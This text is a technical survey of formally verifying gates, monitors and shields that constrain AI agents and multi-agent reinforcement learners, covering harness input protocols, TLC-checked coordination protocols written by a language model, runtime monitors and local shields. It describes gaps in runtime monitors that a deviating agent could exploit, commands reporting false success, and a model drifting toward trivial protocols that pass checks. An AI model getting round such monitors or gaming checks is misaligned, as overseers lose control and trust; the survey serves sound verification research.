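An agent runs shell commands through a harness, a program that launches each command and returns the output. Some harnesses close the command's input, and the command then falls back on a default. The team tried 156 such commands, and 18 reported success without doing what was requested. Other harnesses keep a terminal open and type the agent's keystrokes into it. An agent may queue several lines in advance, and a command that stops to ask a question takes the next line as its reply. In one test, a database script asked for confirmation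 just as the harness typed a queued instruction to change directory. The script accepted that line as the answer and rebuilt the database.

RECEIPT puts a gate between the queue and the terminal. It publishes a report to the agent whenever a command is waiting for input. Let E be the list of reports published so far and c the number that the agent has read. The gate delivers a keystroke only if

c = |E| and (a program is waiting ⇒ the agent has seen its question).

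Otherwise it holds the keystroke back. A second component, the observer, interrupts stuck programs. It does nothing while keystrokes are queued, and it checks again that the program is waiting before sending the signal.

Rules like these can easily be so strict that the agent can't answer at all. So besides seven properties about what must not happen, Yang and colleagues checked that three useful events can still happen: a reply reaches a live program, the observer interrupts a stuck program, and the agent issues a new command after a report. Agenra's "Useful" query serves the same purpose and, like these checks, requires only one successful run.

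The main model has 499 states, and the program in it may exit between any two steps. All seven properties hold with the protocol's rules in place, and five fail without them. The other two hold either way, so the search is no evidence that they depend on the rules. The team checked two more rules separately in a smaller model, using a program that asks four questions. Without those rules, the protocol breaks its invariants in 145 states. With them, the invariants hold in all 114 reachable states.

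The team ran the checks with both TLC and its own state explorer. The two gave the same verdict for every configuration, and whenever the team removed a rule, both returned a shortest counterexample. This agreement makes a bug in either checker, or a mistake in writing the TLA+ version, much less likely. It would not reveal a misunderstanding of how terminals behave, because both checkers search the same automaton.

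The model simplifies the protocol by treating the observer's last look at the program and the signal that follows as a single step. On a real computer, the program can exit between the two, so the team also tested the protocol on real processes. In 17 test cases, they reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events with the relevant rule switched off, and none with it switched on. Eight of the 17 cases concern programs that exit on their own. Another 13 cases test the remaining three rules.

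The team then measured how much the protocol helps an agent on 25 tasks in which a question blocks the required action. The Terminus 2 harness completed 17 tasks alone. It completed 20 with the gate, the observer and a one-line notice in place of the full report, and all 25 with the full report. The ordering rules that TLC checked thus added about three tasks and the wording of the report added five, though these numbers are rough because there was only one run per task.

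### Repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

HELM and RECEIPT are designs that people wrote and then checked. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model write the design and use TLC to find out what is wrong with it. Their subject is coordination among several agents that work at the same time, share resources and send each other messages. TraceFix works in four steps:

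1. From a task description in ordinary language, the language model writes a topology. This lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, the channels between them and the kinds of message each channel may carry.
2. The model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode and that a translator turns into TLA+.
3. TLC searches every order in which the agents could act. It looks for two agents holding the same lock, a deadlock (a state in which unfinished agents all wait for each other), a lock that an agent still holds after everyone has finished, and a message that nobody has read.
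4. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and rewrites the steps, and TLC searches again.

Once a protocol passes, TraceFix copies each agent's steps into that agent's prompt. The topology becomes the rule book of a runtime monitor.

The search is finite because each channel holds only a few messages, three by default. TLC reports a fourth message as a violation. This is safer than stopping exploration at the limit, which could hide runs in which a queue overflows.

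In one draft, a developer agent locks the code repository and then asks for the build server, while a test-running agent locks the build server and then asks for the repository. If each gets its first lock before the other gets its second, both wait forever. In the repaired version, neither agent needs the other's lock.

A longer case involves seven agents writing a survey paper, with six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock that takes 97 steps to reach. The data analyst had handled one request from each of four researchers and stopped. The reviewer then sent one researcher back to revise, and the researcher asked the analyst for new figures. The analyst could no longer reply, so the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The repair replaced the analyst's count of requests with a flag for each researcher, so that the analyst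 keeps running until all four are done. A second repair removed a similar fault from the reviewer, and TLC then found no violation in 7.7 million states.

A trial run would reveal this deadlock only if the reviewer asked for changes late enough. TLC always finds it, because the PlusCal code models the reviewer's decision as an either/or choice and the search follows both branches.

### What "all 48 tasks verified" covers

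Xia and colleagues tried the method on 48 tasks of their own, 16 at each of three levels of difficulty, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the designer. All 48 ended with a protocol that passed TLC, after at most four repairs. Thirty (62.5 per cent) passed at the first attempt, of which 14 were easy, 12 medium and 4 hard.

Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that ran out of time, three with syntax errors and one with an unread message. All nine tasks that involve only locks passed on the first attempt. Taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook remedy for deadlock that language models apply well. The problems came from messages, retries and agents that stop too early.

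TLC finished each final check in under 60 seconds and half of them in under one second. The three slowest checks took 45 to 57 seconds, and all three were among the five largest models, which each have more than two million states. Size therefore seems to affect checking time among the largest models, although the team concludes that checking time does not follow the number of states.

The perfect score needs a qualification because some searches ran out of time. The remedy was to lower the limit on messages or simplify the retries in the model, while the simulated task kept all its retries. TLC therefore verified a simpler protocol than the one the agents had to carry out. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call semantic drift. When they later gave TLC five minutes for each of five hard tasks, one about flexible manufacturing still timed out at the default limit of three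 messages per channel. The other four passed with limits of three, five and seven.

A protocol in which every agent stops immediately would also satisfy the four properties. A language model that repairs drafts until TLC finds no fault could drift toward such a protocol, since removing steps removes faults. The specification does not include the task, so only running the agents can show whether they still complete it.

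### Running the agents

The team ran each task in simulation under four arrangements, using two small OpenAI models from 2025. The table gives the results for the stronger one, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. Some runs included one or two deliberate tool failures. Livelock means agents keep acting without making progress.

| Arrangement | Objectives met, average | Runs with all objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
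|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompts, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompts, no topology check | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The chat-room agents had no locks or channels, and three in five of their tool calls conflicted with another agent's use of a resource. These agents are a weak baseline for judging TLC because they had no designed protocol, checked or unchecked.

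The comparison between the top two rows is fairer, but it measures the effect of the monitor, because both groups had the same tools and prompts derived from the same kind of protocol. With the weaker model, GPT-5 nano, the monitored and mediated agents lost about 15 percentage points of their average score, while the other two groups lost between 30 and 36. One of Xia and colleagues' main claims is that the verified protocol prevented about half of the loss. But the agents with prompts alone were also following that protocol, so enforcement probably explains the difference.

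To isolate the effect of checking, the team ran a separate experiment on 15 tasks, comparing protocols that had passed TLC with ones that had failed, under the same monitor. Across 270 runs, deadlock or livelock occurred in 14.1 per cent of runs with the passing protocols and 31.1 per cent with the failing ones. The average share of objectives met was 82.1 per cent with the passing protocols and 72.6 per cent with the failing ones. The gap was widest when tools failed, which is when agents retry and reach unusual states that TLC had already explored.

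One of those 15 tasks contained the circular wait between the repository and the build server. The faulty version never deadlocked in nine runs, so testing alone might have passed it. But it met only 79.2 per cent of its objectives with one tool failure and 70.8 per cent with two, while the repaired version met them all.

### What the monitor enforces

When an agent tries to send or receive a message, or to take or release a lock, the monitor looks up the operation in the topology. It rejects messages on undeclared channels, messages with unknown labels and requests for locks outside the topology. The locks themselves make an agent wait while another agent holds them, so two agents can never hold the same lock at once. In the 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, the monitor rejected 1,354 operations, or about three per run. With GPT-5 nano, it rejected 2,350.

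The monitor does not check the order of operations, so the agents themselves must take locks in the right sequence, wait for a reply before continuing and stay until the others have finished. An agent that deviates from its prompt can therefore reintroduce a deadlock that TLC had ruled out, and the team attributes the remaining 8.8 per cent to this.

The gap is wider than that figure suggests. A repair changes the agents' steps but never the topology, so the monitor allows exactly the same operations before and after a repair. Anything TLC's counterexamples contributed exists at run time only as text in a prompt. Ray's result on a gate's memory implies that the monitor cannot do better as it stands, because it keeps no record of the steps an agent has completed.

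Xia and colleagues propose adding a counter for each agent that records its progress through its verified steps, so that the gate could reject any action taken out of order. The mediator in the table shows the drawback of strict control. It controls every lock and message and produced the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met all their objectives because its agents could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A gate that enforces the order of steps will block useful recoveries unless the verified protocol already includes them.

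### A finished search and an unfinished one

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) uses TLC to check a gate on information. Pramāṇa is a format for recording the claims that agents make in regulated work such as insurance underwriting. An agent emits a claim with its source, a verifier compares the two, and the system either shows the claim to the person the agent works for or suppresses it.

The central invariant is that a person sees a claim only if the audit trail contains separate entries for its emission, verification and disclosure. The other four invariants require that an agent emits each claim at most once, that each claim gets at most one final verdict, that the trail records every final verdict, suppression and disclosure, and that the system never both suppresses and shows a claim. All five would hold even if no agent ever emitted a claim.

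| Model | Distinct states | States left to explore | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | 2,345 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 4,601 | 0 | 0 |
| Concurrency | 31,617 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger run with three claims | over 166 million | unknown | 0 |

The first three searches finished, visiting 38,563 states in total. Within the limits of each model (two claims and at most six entries in the audit trail), no run of any length breaks the invariants that Kadaboina checked there. Six entries are enough for both claims to pass through emission, verification and disclosure.

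The larger search stopped when it ran out of computing power. It visited over 4,000 times as many states as the other three together, but it supports a weaker conclusion about its own model. TLC searches breadth-first, so it had checked every execution up to some number of steps and only part of what lies beyond. The result therefore holds only up to that number of steps, which was set by the computer's capacity and isn't given in the paper. A violation could occur one step later. The total number of states is also unknown, so there is no way to tell what fraction of the model the 166 million states represent.

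The run still has some value as the only one with three claims, and Kadaboina presents it as a supplement, but the name "partial-exhaustive" overstates its coverage. Readers of such reports can check the line where TLC prints how many states remain on the queue. If the number is not zero, the search is a sample biased towards short executions.

Much of the growth probably comes from how the model stores its audit trail. The trail is a sequence, so two runs with the same events in a different order end in different states. Two claims with three entries each can produce 20 different orders, and three claims can produce 1,680, not counting differences in which agent or verifier was involved. In the lifecycle model, 2,345 of the 2,349 states TLC generated were distinct, so it could merge almost none of them.

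None of the five invariants depends on the order of entries. A model that recorded only how many entries of each kind each claim has would merge all 1,680 orders into one final state, and a search with three claims might then finish. Kadaboina leaves the proof for larger systems to future work with TLAPS, the proof system that Khan used for SoundGate.

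## Shields that look ahead for several learning agents

SoundGate and the corridor gate can always refuse everything and leave the system as it is, so they only need to check the next state. Many physical systems keep moving when nobody acts, so refusing everything would not leave them as they are.

### A cart that can't stop in time

A cart runs along a track with cells 1 to 3, and cell 4 is a hazard. On each turn an agent can push the cart or wait. A push moves a resting cart one cell to the right and leaves it rolling. On the next turn the cart rolls one more cell and stops, whatever the agent does.

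Suppose the cart is at rest in cell 2 and the agent proposes a push. The next state would be "cell 3, rolling", which breaks no rule, so a one-step gate admits the push. On the following turn the gate blocks every command, but the cart keeps rolling without one and enters the hazard.

By the earlier formula this gate is sound, but a sound gate keeps a system safe only if nothing except admitted actions can bring about an unsafe state. (The orchard also changes by itself, but regrowth only adds apples, so a one-step rule is enough there.)

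An exhaustive search that follows the cart's own movement would find the fault and print a two-step counterexample, but only if the cart starts in cell 2. A push from cell 1 carries the cart through cell 2 to cell 3, where it stops and the gate blocks any further push. A search from cell 1 would therefore miss the fault.

### Computing which states are already lost

A shield avoids this problem by working out in advance from which states safety can still be guaranteed. The standard algorithm works backwards from the danger:

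1. Put every safe state into a set W.
2. For each state in W, look for an action after which every state the environment could produce is still in W. Remove all the states that have no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full round removes nothing.

The algorithm must stop, because W is finite and every round except the last makes it smaller. For the cart, it needs two rounds.

| State | What can follow | Round 1 | Round 2 |
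|---|---|---|---|
| At rest in 1 | At rest in 1, or rolling in 2 after a push | Keep | Keep |
| At rest in 2 | At rest in 2, or rolling in 3 after a push | Keep | Keep |
| At rest in 3 | At rest in 3, or the hazard after a push | Keep | Keep |
| Rolling in 2 | At rest in 3 | Keep | Keep |
| Rolling in 3 | The hazard | Remove | |

The shield then allows an action if and only if every state that could follow is in the final W. It allows a push from cell 1 but blocks one from cell 2, because "rolling in 3" is no longer in W.

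The words "every state the environment could produce" matter when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the track is slippery, and a rolling cart may stop after the next cell or keep rolling. Round 1 again removes "rolling in 3". Round 2 also removes "rolling in 2", since the cart might still be rolling when it reaches cell 3. Round 3 removes nothing, and the shield now blocks every push, even from cell 1. If the starting state is removed from W, no shield can guarantee safety.

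If a refused action changes nothing and the environment does no harm, the system can stay in any safe state. The first round then removes no states, so the shield is the same as the one-step gate.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis partly about shields, gives the running time as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. To reach that speed, a program must re-examine only the states from which an action could lead to a state it has just removed, rather than the whole set in every round.

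### Why the result is sound and as permissive as possible

The shield is sound because the algorithm stops only when every state in W is safe and has at least one admitted action, and every admitted action keeps the system in W. "The system is in W" is therefore an inductive invariant of the shielded system.

The other half of the argument concerns the states the algorithm removed. In a state removed in round 1, every action could lead directly to an unsafe state. In a state removed in round 2, every action could lead to an unsafe state or to one removed in round 1. By the same reasoning, bad luck in the environment can cause a violation within k turns from any state removed in round k, whatever the agent does. An action that might lead out of W therefore creates a risk that no later decision can remove, so every sound shield has to block it.

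The computed shield admits every action that any sound shield admits. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes it as the union of all shields for the same rule, and there is only one such shield. It is complete if a "safe action" means one after which safety can still be guaranteed.

This kind of completeness relies on worst-case assumptions about the environment. When Brorholt and colleagues compute a shield for a system with random events, they consider only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. A designer willing to accept small risks would find the shield too strict.

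### Agents that learn by colliding

Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. An agent that learns about collisions only from penalties has to collide first. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), by ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, describes experiments in which pairs of agents navigated four grid maps under progressively higher collision penalties. With the simpler of two learning methods, no penalty guaranteed an end to collisions. On two maps, the agents instead learned to stop trying to reach their targets.

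The team then added a centralised shield, a single program that checks all the agents' proposed actions together. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalises the agents whose actions it changed. There were no collisions on any map. On three of the four maps, the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps than agents using the same learning method without a shield.

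Their worked example, two agents in a corridor, also forbids neighbouring agents from swapping places, which the warehouse gate's three invariants allowed.

### How quickly a central shield becomes too large

Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions as well as joint states. With k states and m actions per agent, the algorithm may have to examine kⁿ × mⁿ state-action pairs for n agents. In the earlier warehouse of 100 cells, with five actions per robot, that is 500 pairs for one robot, 250,000 for two and 125 million for three.

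ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed all their shields within two minutes on an ordinary computer, but they could not compute a central one for more than two agents on their maps. Brorholt and colleagues reached a similar limit with a platoon, a line of cars that each follow the one ahead. With three cars, two of them controlled by agents, they stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete and on course to take more than 16 days. They obtained a central shield only by cutting the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, and the computation still took 78 minutes.

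One remedy is to divide the map among several shields. Each of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' "factored" shields monitors a small block of cells, and an agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. If either shield blocks the move, the agent takes a default action such as staying put. With blocks of 5 × 5 cells, four agents completed 20,000 training episodes in each of two navigation tasks without a collision. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other.

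Factored shields delayed the agents at the borders. On one of the two-agent maps, the agents' average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one. The method also needs a safe default action, which a cart already rolling towards a hazard doesn't have. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method saves little work when many agents interact at once.

### A crossing that only one agent may enter

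A central shield has to know every agent's proposed action before any agent acts, so the agents need a fast, reliable connection to it. Designers often want each agent to carry its own shield and decide alone, but this approach loses completeness, even in a very small example.

Two agents are at a crossing. Each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. A central shield allows three joint actions: both wait, only the first goes, or only the second goes. Local shields can't reproduce this set. Each one gives its own agent a list of permitted actions, and since the agents choose independently, any combination from the two lists can occur. If both lists contain "go", the agents can collide. To prevent this, at most one list can contain "go", which leaves at most two joint actions.

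| How the shields decide | Joint actions allowed | Collisions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One central shield | 3 | 0 |
| Each allows whatever could be safe if the other cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Each allows only what is safe whatever the other does | 1 | 0 |
| One agent has right of way | 2 | 0 |

The second row shows what happens if a designer makes the easy mistake of hiding the other agent from each shield's view. Going is sometimes safe for each agent considered alone, so both shields permit it. Brorholt and colleagues give an equivalent example.

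The loss grows with the number of agents. If ten agents meet at a crossing that only one may enter, a central shield allows 11 joint actions, while independent shields still allow at most two.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives a simple procedure for turning a central shield into local ones. For each state, the procedure picks one safe joint action and gives each agent its part of it. It then tries adding other actions to the agents' lists of allowed actions one at a time, and keeps each only if every combination it creates is safe. At the crossing, it might begin with both agents waiting. It can add "go" for the first agent, since the second always waits. It then rejects "go" for the second agent, because both could go at once. The first agent now has right of way, and would keep it permanently if the crossing had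 only this one state. A shared turn counter in the state could let the right of way alternate, but each turn would still allow only two joint actions.

Local shields must also track the state without access to the other agents' actions. The procedure therefore rejects additions that would prevent an agent from determining its shield's next state. It is guaranteed to return a maximally permissive result only if the central shield already consists of independent lists and causes no such ambiguity. Soundness is much easier to preserve because fixing one safe joint action for each state in advance is always enough, although this leaves the agents nothing to learn.

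The approach also works for agents that can't stop immediately. Melcer (2024) tested decentralised shields on grid tasks, including one with momentum, and reports that the shielded agents never collided during training or evaluation. Unshielded agents collided thousands of times during training.

### Guarantees passed along a line of cars

Melcer and colleagues start from a central shield, so their method cannot be used when that shield is too large to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compute the local shields directly. In their platoon of ten cars, the environment controls the front car and nine agents control the others. Once a second, each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, seeing only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

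If speeds take the 16 even values from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps are whole numbers of metres, one agent's view has about 51,000 states. Three cars together have about 160 million, and ten have about 5 × 10³². Nine small shields are therefore easy to compute, if they exist.

For most of the cars, the algorithm at first finds no state from which the car is sure to stay safe. A car can't stop the one behind from driving into it, so the algorithm has to allow for a collision. This would bring both cars to a standstill, after which the damaged car can't guarantee anything.

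Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting each shield rely on the guarantees of other shields. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without relying on another shield. The next car's shield may assume that the rearmost car won't hit it and guarantees its own gap on that basis, and so on up the line. In their general rule, agent i may rely only on the guarantees of agents 1 to i − 1. Without such an order, the reasoning could be circular. At the crossing, each shield could assume that the other will prevent the collision, and both would let their agents go.

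The order greatly affects computation time. With three cars and gaps below 50 metres, the local shields took 3 seconds to compute and the central one took 78 minutes. For the full range of gaps, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents can use copies of it because they face the same problem.

A second test involved a chemical plant with ten linked production units. Each agent sees only its own tank and a timer, and controls three inflows. Brorholt and colleagues count nine actions per agent, although three valves that are each open or closed would give eight. Either count gives more than a billion joint actions. Computing all the local shields took less than a second.

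No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply customers must not run empty. The outside supplier for one of those two can't always meet demand alone, so that tank's shield has to assume that the units feeding it won't run empty. Every unit must therefore keep some liquid in its tank. This requirement is stricter than the original rule and blocks some harmless actions, such as emptying an upstream tank when nobody needs its contents.

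How quickly the shields can be computed depends on people choosing suitable guarantees and ordering them. Brorholt and colleagues call finding these guarantees "an art" and leave automating it to future work. The agents don't need to communicate for the shields to work once they are running, but the shields are computed from a model that divides speeds, distances and volumes into steps.

The shields also affected what the agents learned. In the platoon, where the cost is the total of the gaps, shielded agents trained one after another reached 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded agents acting at random. The best unshielded agents reached 16,854, but they did so by driving very close together and risking a crash. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents.

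### Contracts that an algorithm checks as a whole

In some problems the agents have no natural order, because each needs a guarantee from the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows these circular guarantees by checking them all at once. A contract gives each agent one rule to keep, and together the rules must imply the safety rule for the whole system.

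To certify a contract, a program runs the algorithm from the cart example with two changes. First, each state also records whether every agent has kept its promise so far. Second, a state stays in W only if the program can give each agent a list of actions such that every combination of one action from each list leads back into W. The circle does no harm here because the program checks these combinations directly instead of relying on any agent's promise.

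At the crossing, one contract might require the second agent to wait, leaving the first free to go or wait. The reverse contract requires the first to wait and leaves the second free. Each contract allows only two of the three safe joint actions, so the limit on independent lists still applies. But if the team earns the most reward when the first agent goes, a suitable contract allows this, whereas shields that must be safe whatever the other agent does would block it.

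Adalat and colleagues generate candidate contracts from a limited set of formulas and keep those that pass certification. During training, a selection program tries the certified contracts in turn, then increasingly selects those under which the team gets higher rewards. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single certified contract. Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks.

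| Benchmark | Agents | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | Gaps stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No failed attempts to collect food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | No train ends up in deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | 2 | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | Unloaded robots make way for requested deliveries | 1,369 | 16 |
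| Pressure Plate | 3 | The runner always has a way back until the goal | 2 | 1 |

The benefit of promises is clearest in Pressure Plate. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates, while a third runs through the doors to a goal. The runner must never be cut off from the way back. Without promises, a holder might step off its plate at any moment, so a cautious shield keeps the runner out of the doorways and the runner can't reach the goal. Under the certified contract, each holder promises to stay on its plate until an agent reaches the goal, so the runner's shield lets it through. In Pressure Plate, Connector and RWARE, no set of independent local shields can enforce the chosen rule without such promises.

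These systems are much smaller than those of Brorholt and colleagues. The platoon has two controlled cars instead of nine, with speeds between 0 and 2 and gaps below 20. Training with contracts took between half an hour and just over an hour per run, about as long as with ordinary local shields. Those times exclude building the library of certified contracts, which is the step to compare with Brorholt and colleagues' 6.5 seconds.

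The safety proof also assumes that the finite model exactly represents everything relevant to the rules, and that each agent can work out its permitted actions from what it observes. The agents can reach the best safe behaviour only if some contract in the library permits it, and even then the selection program is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

### When agents can't see everything

In the crossing example, both agents could see the whole situation. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) considers agents that see different things and can't communicate. In one of its examples, two agents each choose between two actions. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the two states apart.

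The system is safe if the second agent always takes the same action and the first adapts. No shield works with the roles reversed, because the second agent would have to adapt to a difference it can't see. A procedure that looks at each state separately might pick the wrong arrangement, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore express the choice as a large logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. No algorithm can solve every problem of this general kind, so theirs sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists.

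Memory can partly make up for what an agent can't see. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each local shield a record of all the situations that fit its agent's observations so far. With this record, even two agents that see nothing can safely swap sides of a small grid. Their starting positions are known, so the shields can prescribe a safe sequence of moves, and each shield only has to count the turns.

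Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with a permissive one on small grids, using agents that chose at random from the permitted actions. The results below are for a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles in nine of its 16 cells.

| Agents | How far each sees | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield failed | Runs in which all reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
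| 2 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The cautious shield never fails, but it often keeps agents where they are, so few of them arrive. The permissive shield lets far more agents arrive when they can see enough. When they can't, it may reach a point where no action is safe in every situation its agent might be in. Yang and Yoshida count this as a shield failure, not a collision. An agent on a grid can stop, but a rolling cart could end up in the hazard after the same failure. The central algorithm removes such dead ends from W in advance. As in the warehouse, the rule doesn't forbid head-on swaps.

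To reduce the size of the problem, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a partly visible environment into smaller models and computes their shields in parallel. Cano Córdoba extends shields to sensor readings that arrive late.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) adapts a shield that assumes perfect sensors to work with noisy ones. The adapted shield allows an action only if the probability that the original shield would allow it meets a chosen threshold. Suppose a camera reading gives a probability of between 85 and 95 per cent that the cart is at rest in cell 1, where a push is safe, and the cart is otherwise in cell 2, where a push is unsafe. The method uses the lower figure, 85 per cent, so it would allow the push at a threshold of 80 per cent and block it at 90. At the 80 per cent threshold,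 up to 15 per cent of such pushes could send the cart into the hazard.

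## Checking a gate for any number of agents

Brorholt and colleagues could give all nine cars copies of one shield because each car faced the same problem, as a tenth would have. Most finite checks don't extend so easily to more agents. A search with four agents establishes nothing about five unless a further argument connects the two sizes.

### No method works for every system

Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary system, whether it is correct for every number of processes. According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), this is true even if each process follows a finite-state program, where checking any one number of processes is a finite search.

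No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is safe for every number of agents, because a row of simple agents can act as a computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of cells, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. In this construction, each agent stores one cell of the tape, and a state is unsafe if the machine has halted. A row of n agents can run the machine for as long as it needs no more than n cells. A machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so some row is long enough to reach an unsafe state. An algorithm that could decide whether every row is safe could therefore decide whether the machine halts.

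Checking larger and larger systems will eventually find any violation that exists, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that none exists. A particular gate can still have a proof that covers systems of every size, as SoundGate does.

Whether an algorithm can check a gate for any number of agents depends on how the agents communicate. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies identical agents that share counters, all starting at zero. An agent can raise a counter, lower it if it is above zero, or test whether it is zero. The problem is to decide whether, for some number of agents, one of them can reach a given state. This is undecidable with several counters and zero tests. An algorithm can decide it in polynomial time if there is only one counter, or if there are several counters but no zero tests.

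Without zero tests, the problem is easier for an unlimited number of agents than for one. Checking a single agent can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of its program. For an unlimited number, the algorithm only has to list the states that some agent can reach and the counters that some agent can raise. If one agent can raise a counter once, enough copies of it can raise the counter as high as necessary, so the algorithm can assume that this counter never runs out.

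That shortcut fails for locks and quotas, which start above zero. Adding agents doesn't increase a quota of one email. Roupin points out that a counter starting at one would single out the first agent to lower it, which brings back the harder problem of a single agent.

### When a small system settles every larger one

Suppose a gate lets one robot at a time into an aisle. It sets a lock when a robot enters and clears the lock when that robot leaves. A waiting robot can also withdraw for good, perhaps for repairs. The programmer mistakenly makes the gate clear the lock on every withdrawal too.

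With two robots, the model has ten reachable states, and the gate decides correctly in all of them. A collision needs both robots in the aisle, so neither can have withdrawn, and the faulty code never runs. With three robots, A can enter, C can withdraw, and the gate then lets B in while A is still in the aisle. An exhaustive check would therefore need a third robot to catch the fault.

Checking four robots would add nothing, because if the rule holds in systems of up to three robots, it holds in all larger ones. Suppose two robots are in the aisle together for the first time in a system of any size, and call them A and B in order of entry. The gate admitted B, so something had cleared the lock after A set it. A had not left and no other robot was inside, so a waiting robot must have cleared the lock by withdrawing. Those three robots can produce the same collision on their own, which makes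 three the cutoff for this rule.

A cutoff theorem applies this kind of argument to a whole class of systems at once. The usual proof takes a violation in a large system, removes most of the agents and shows that the rest can still reach a violation. This works best if the agents are identical and can learn little about how many others there are. For example, if agents in a ring communicate only by passing a token to the next agent, each agent knows whether it holds the token but can't tell a long ring from a short one.

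*Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) credits Emerson and Namjoshi with early cutoffs for symmetric rings. Vojnar (2006), in *Cut-offs and Automata in Formal Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, presents cutoffs for processes that share resources. Cutoffs don't always require identical agents. The 2026 paper proves one for a restricted class of programs that translate one structured model into another. This cutoff relies on the programs working in layers and never undoing earlier results, and it makes a bounded check a complete proof.

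### Whether most faults are small

An engineer without a cutoff theorem may rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up in small instances. Exceptions are easy to construct. For example, if the aisle gate cleared its lock only on every tenth withdrawal, the smallest system with a collision would have 12 robots. The hypothesis is about the mistakes programmers actually make, so it needs evidence.

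*Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) tested a tool called WyQC on benchmark programs with planted faults. WyQC runs a program on inputs up to a chosen size and compares the results with a specification. For 23 of 31 benchmarks, it detected faults best with medium-sized inputs.

That supports the hypothesis only weakly. Each run had a 60-second limit, and reaching it counted as a missed fault, so large inputs scored worse partly because they took longer. The experiment shows that medium sizes are a good use of limited time, but larger inputs might still reveal more faults. One benchmark, a tic-tac-toe program, had no valid inputs until the tool tried arrays of nine elements, so a smaller search would have passed any faulty version of it.

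The experiment also varied the input size of one program, not the number of agents. Among the gates described earlier, SoundGate fits the hypothesis, since two runs and two keys were enough to expose all three of its real defects. Agenra's email policy shows the risk of searching only short runs, because a search to six events would have missed the second email, which appeared at eight events.

### Searching backwards from the unsafe states

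*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a method that searches systems of all sizes at once for unsafe states that the agents can reach. A finite template describes each kind of agent, and a system can contain any number of copies of it. A single separate component, the environment, can hold shared records such as a lock.

An earlier method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio looks for a cutoff. For some kinds of communication it first has to test whether one exists, and if the test fails, it stops without an answer. Felli and colleagues need no cutoff because they start from the unsafe states. The possible starting states are infinitely many, one for each number of agents, but a short formula such as "at least two robots are in the aisle" describes the unsafe states of every size. The search works as follows:

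1. Let φ be the formula for the unsafe states, and let B, the set of states already covered, be empty.
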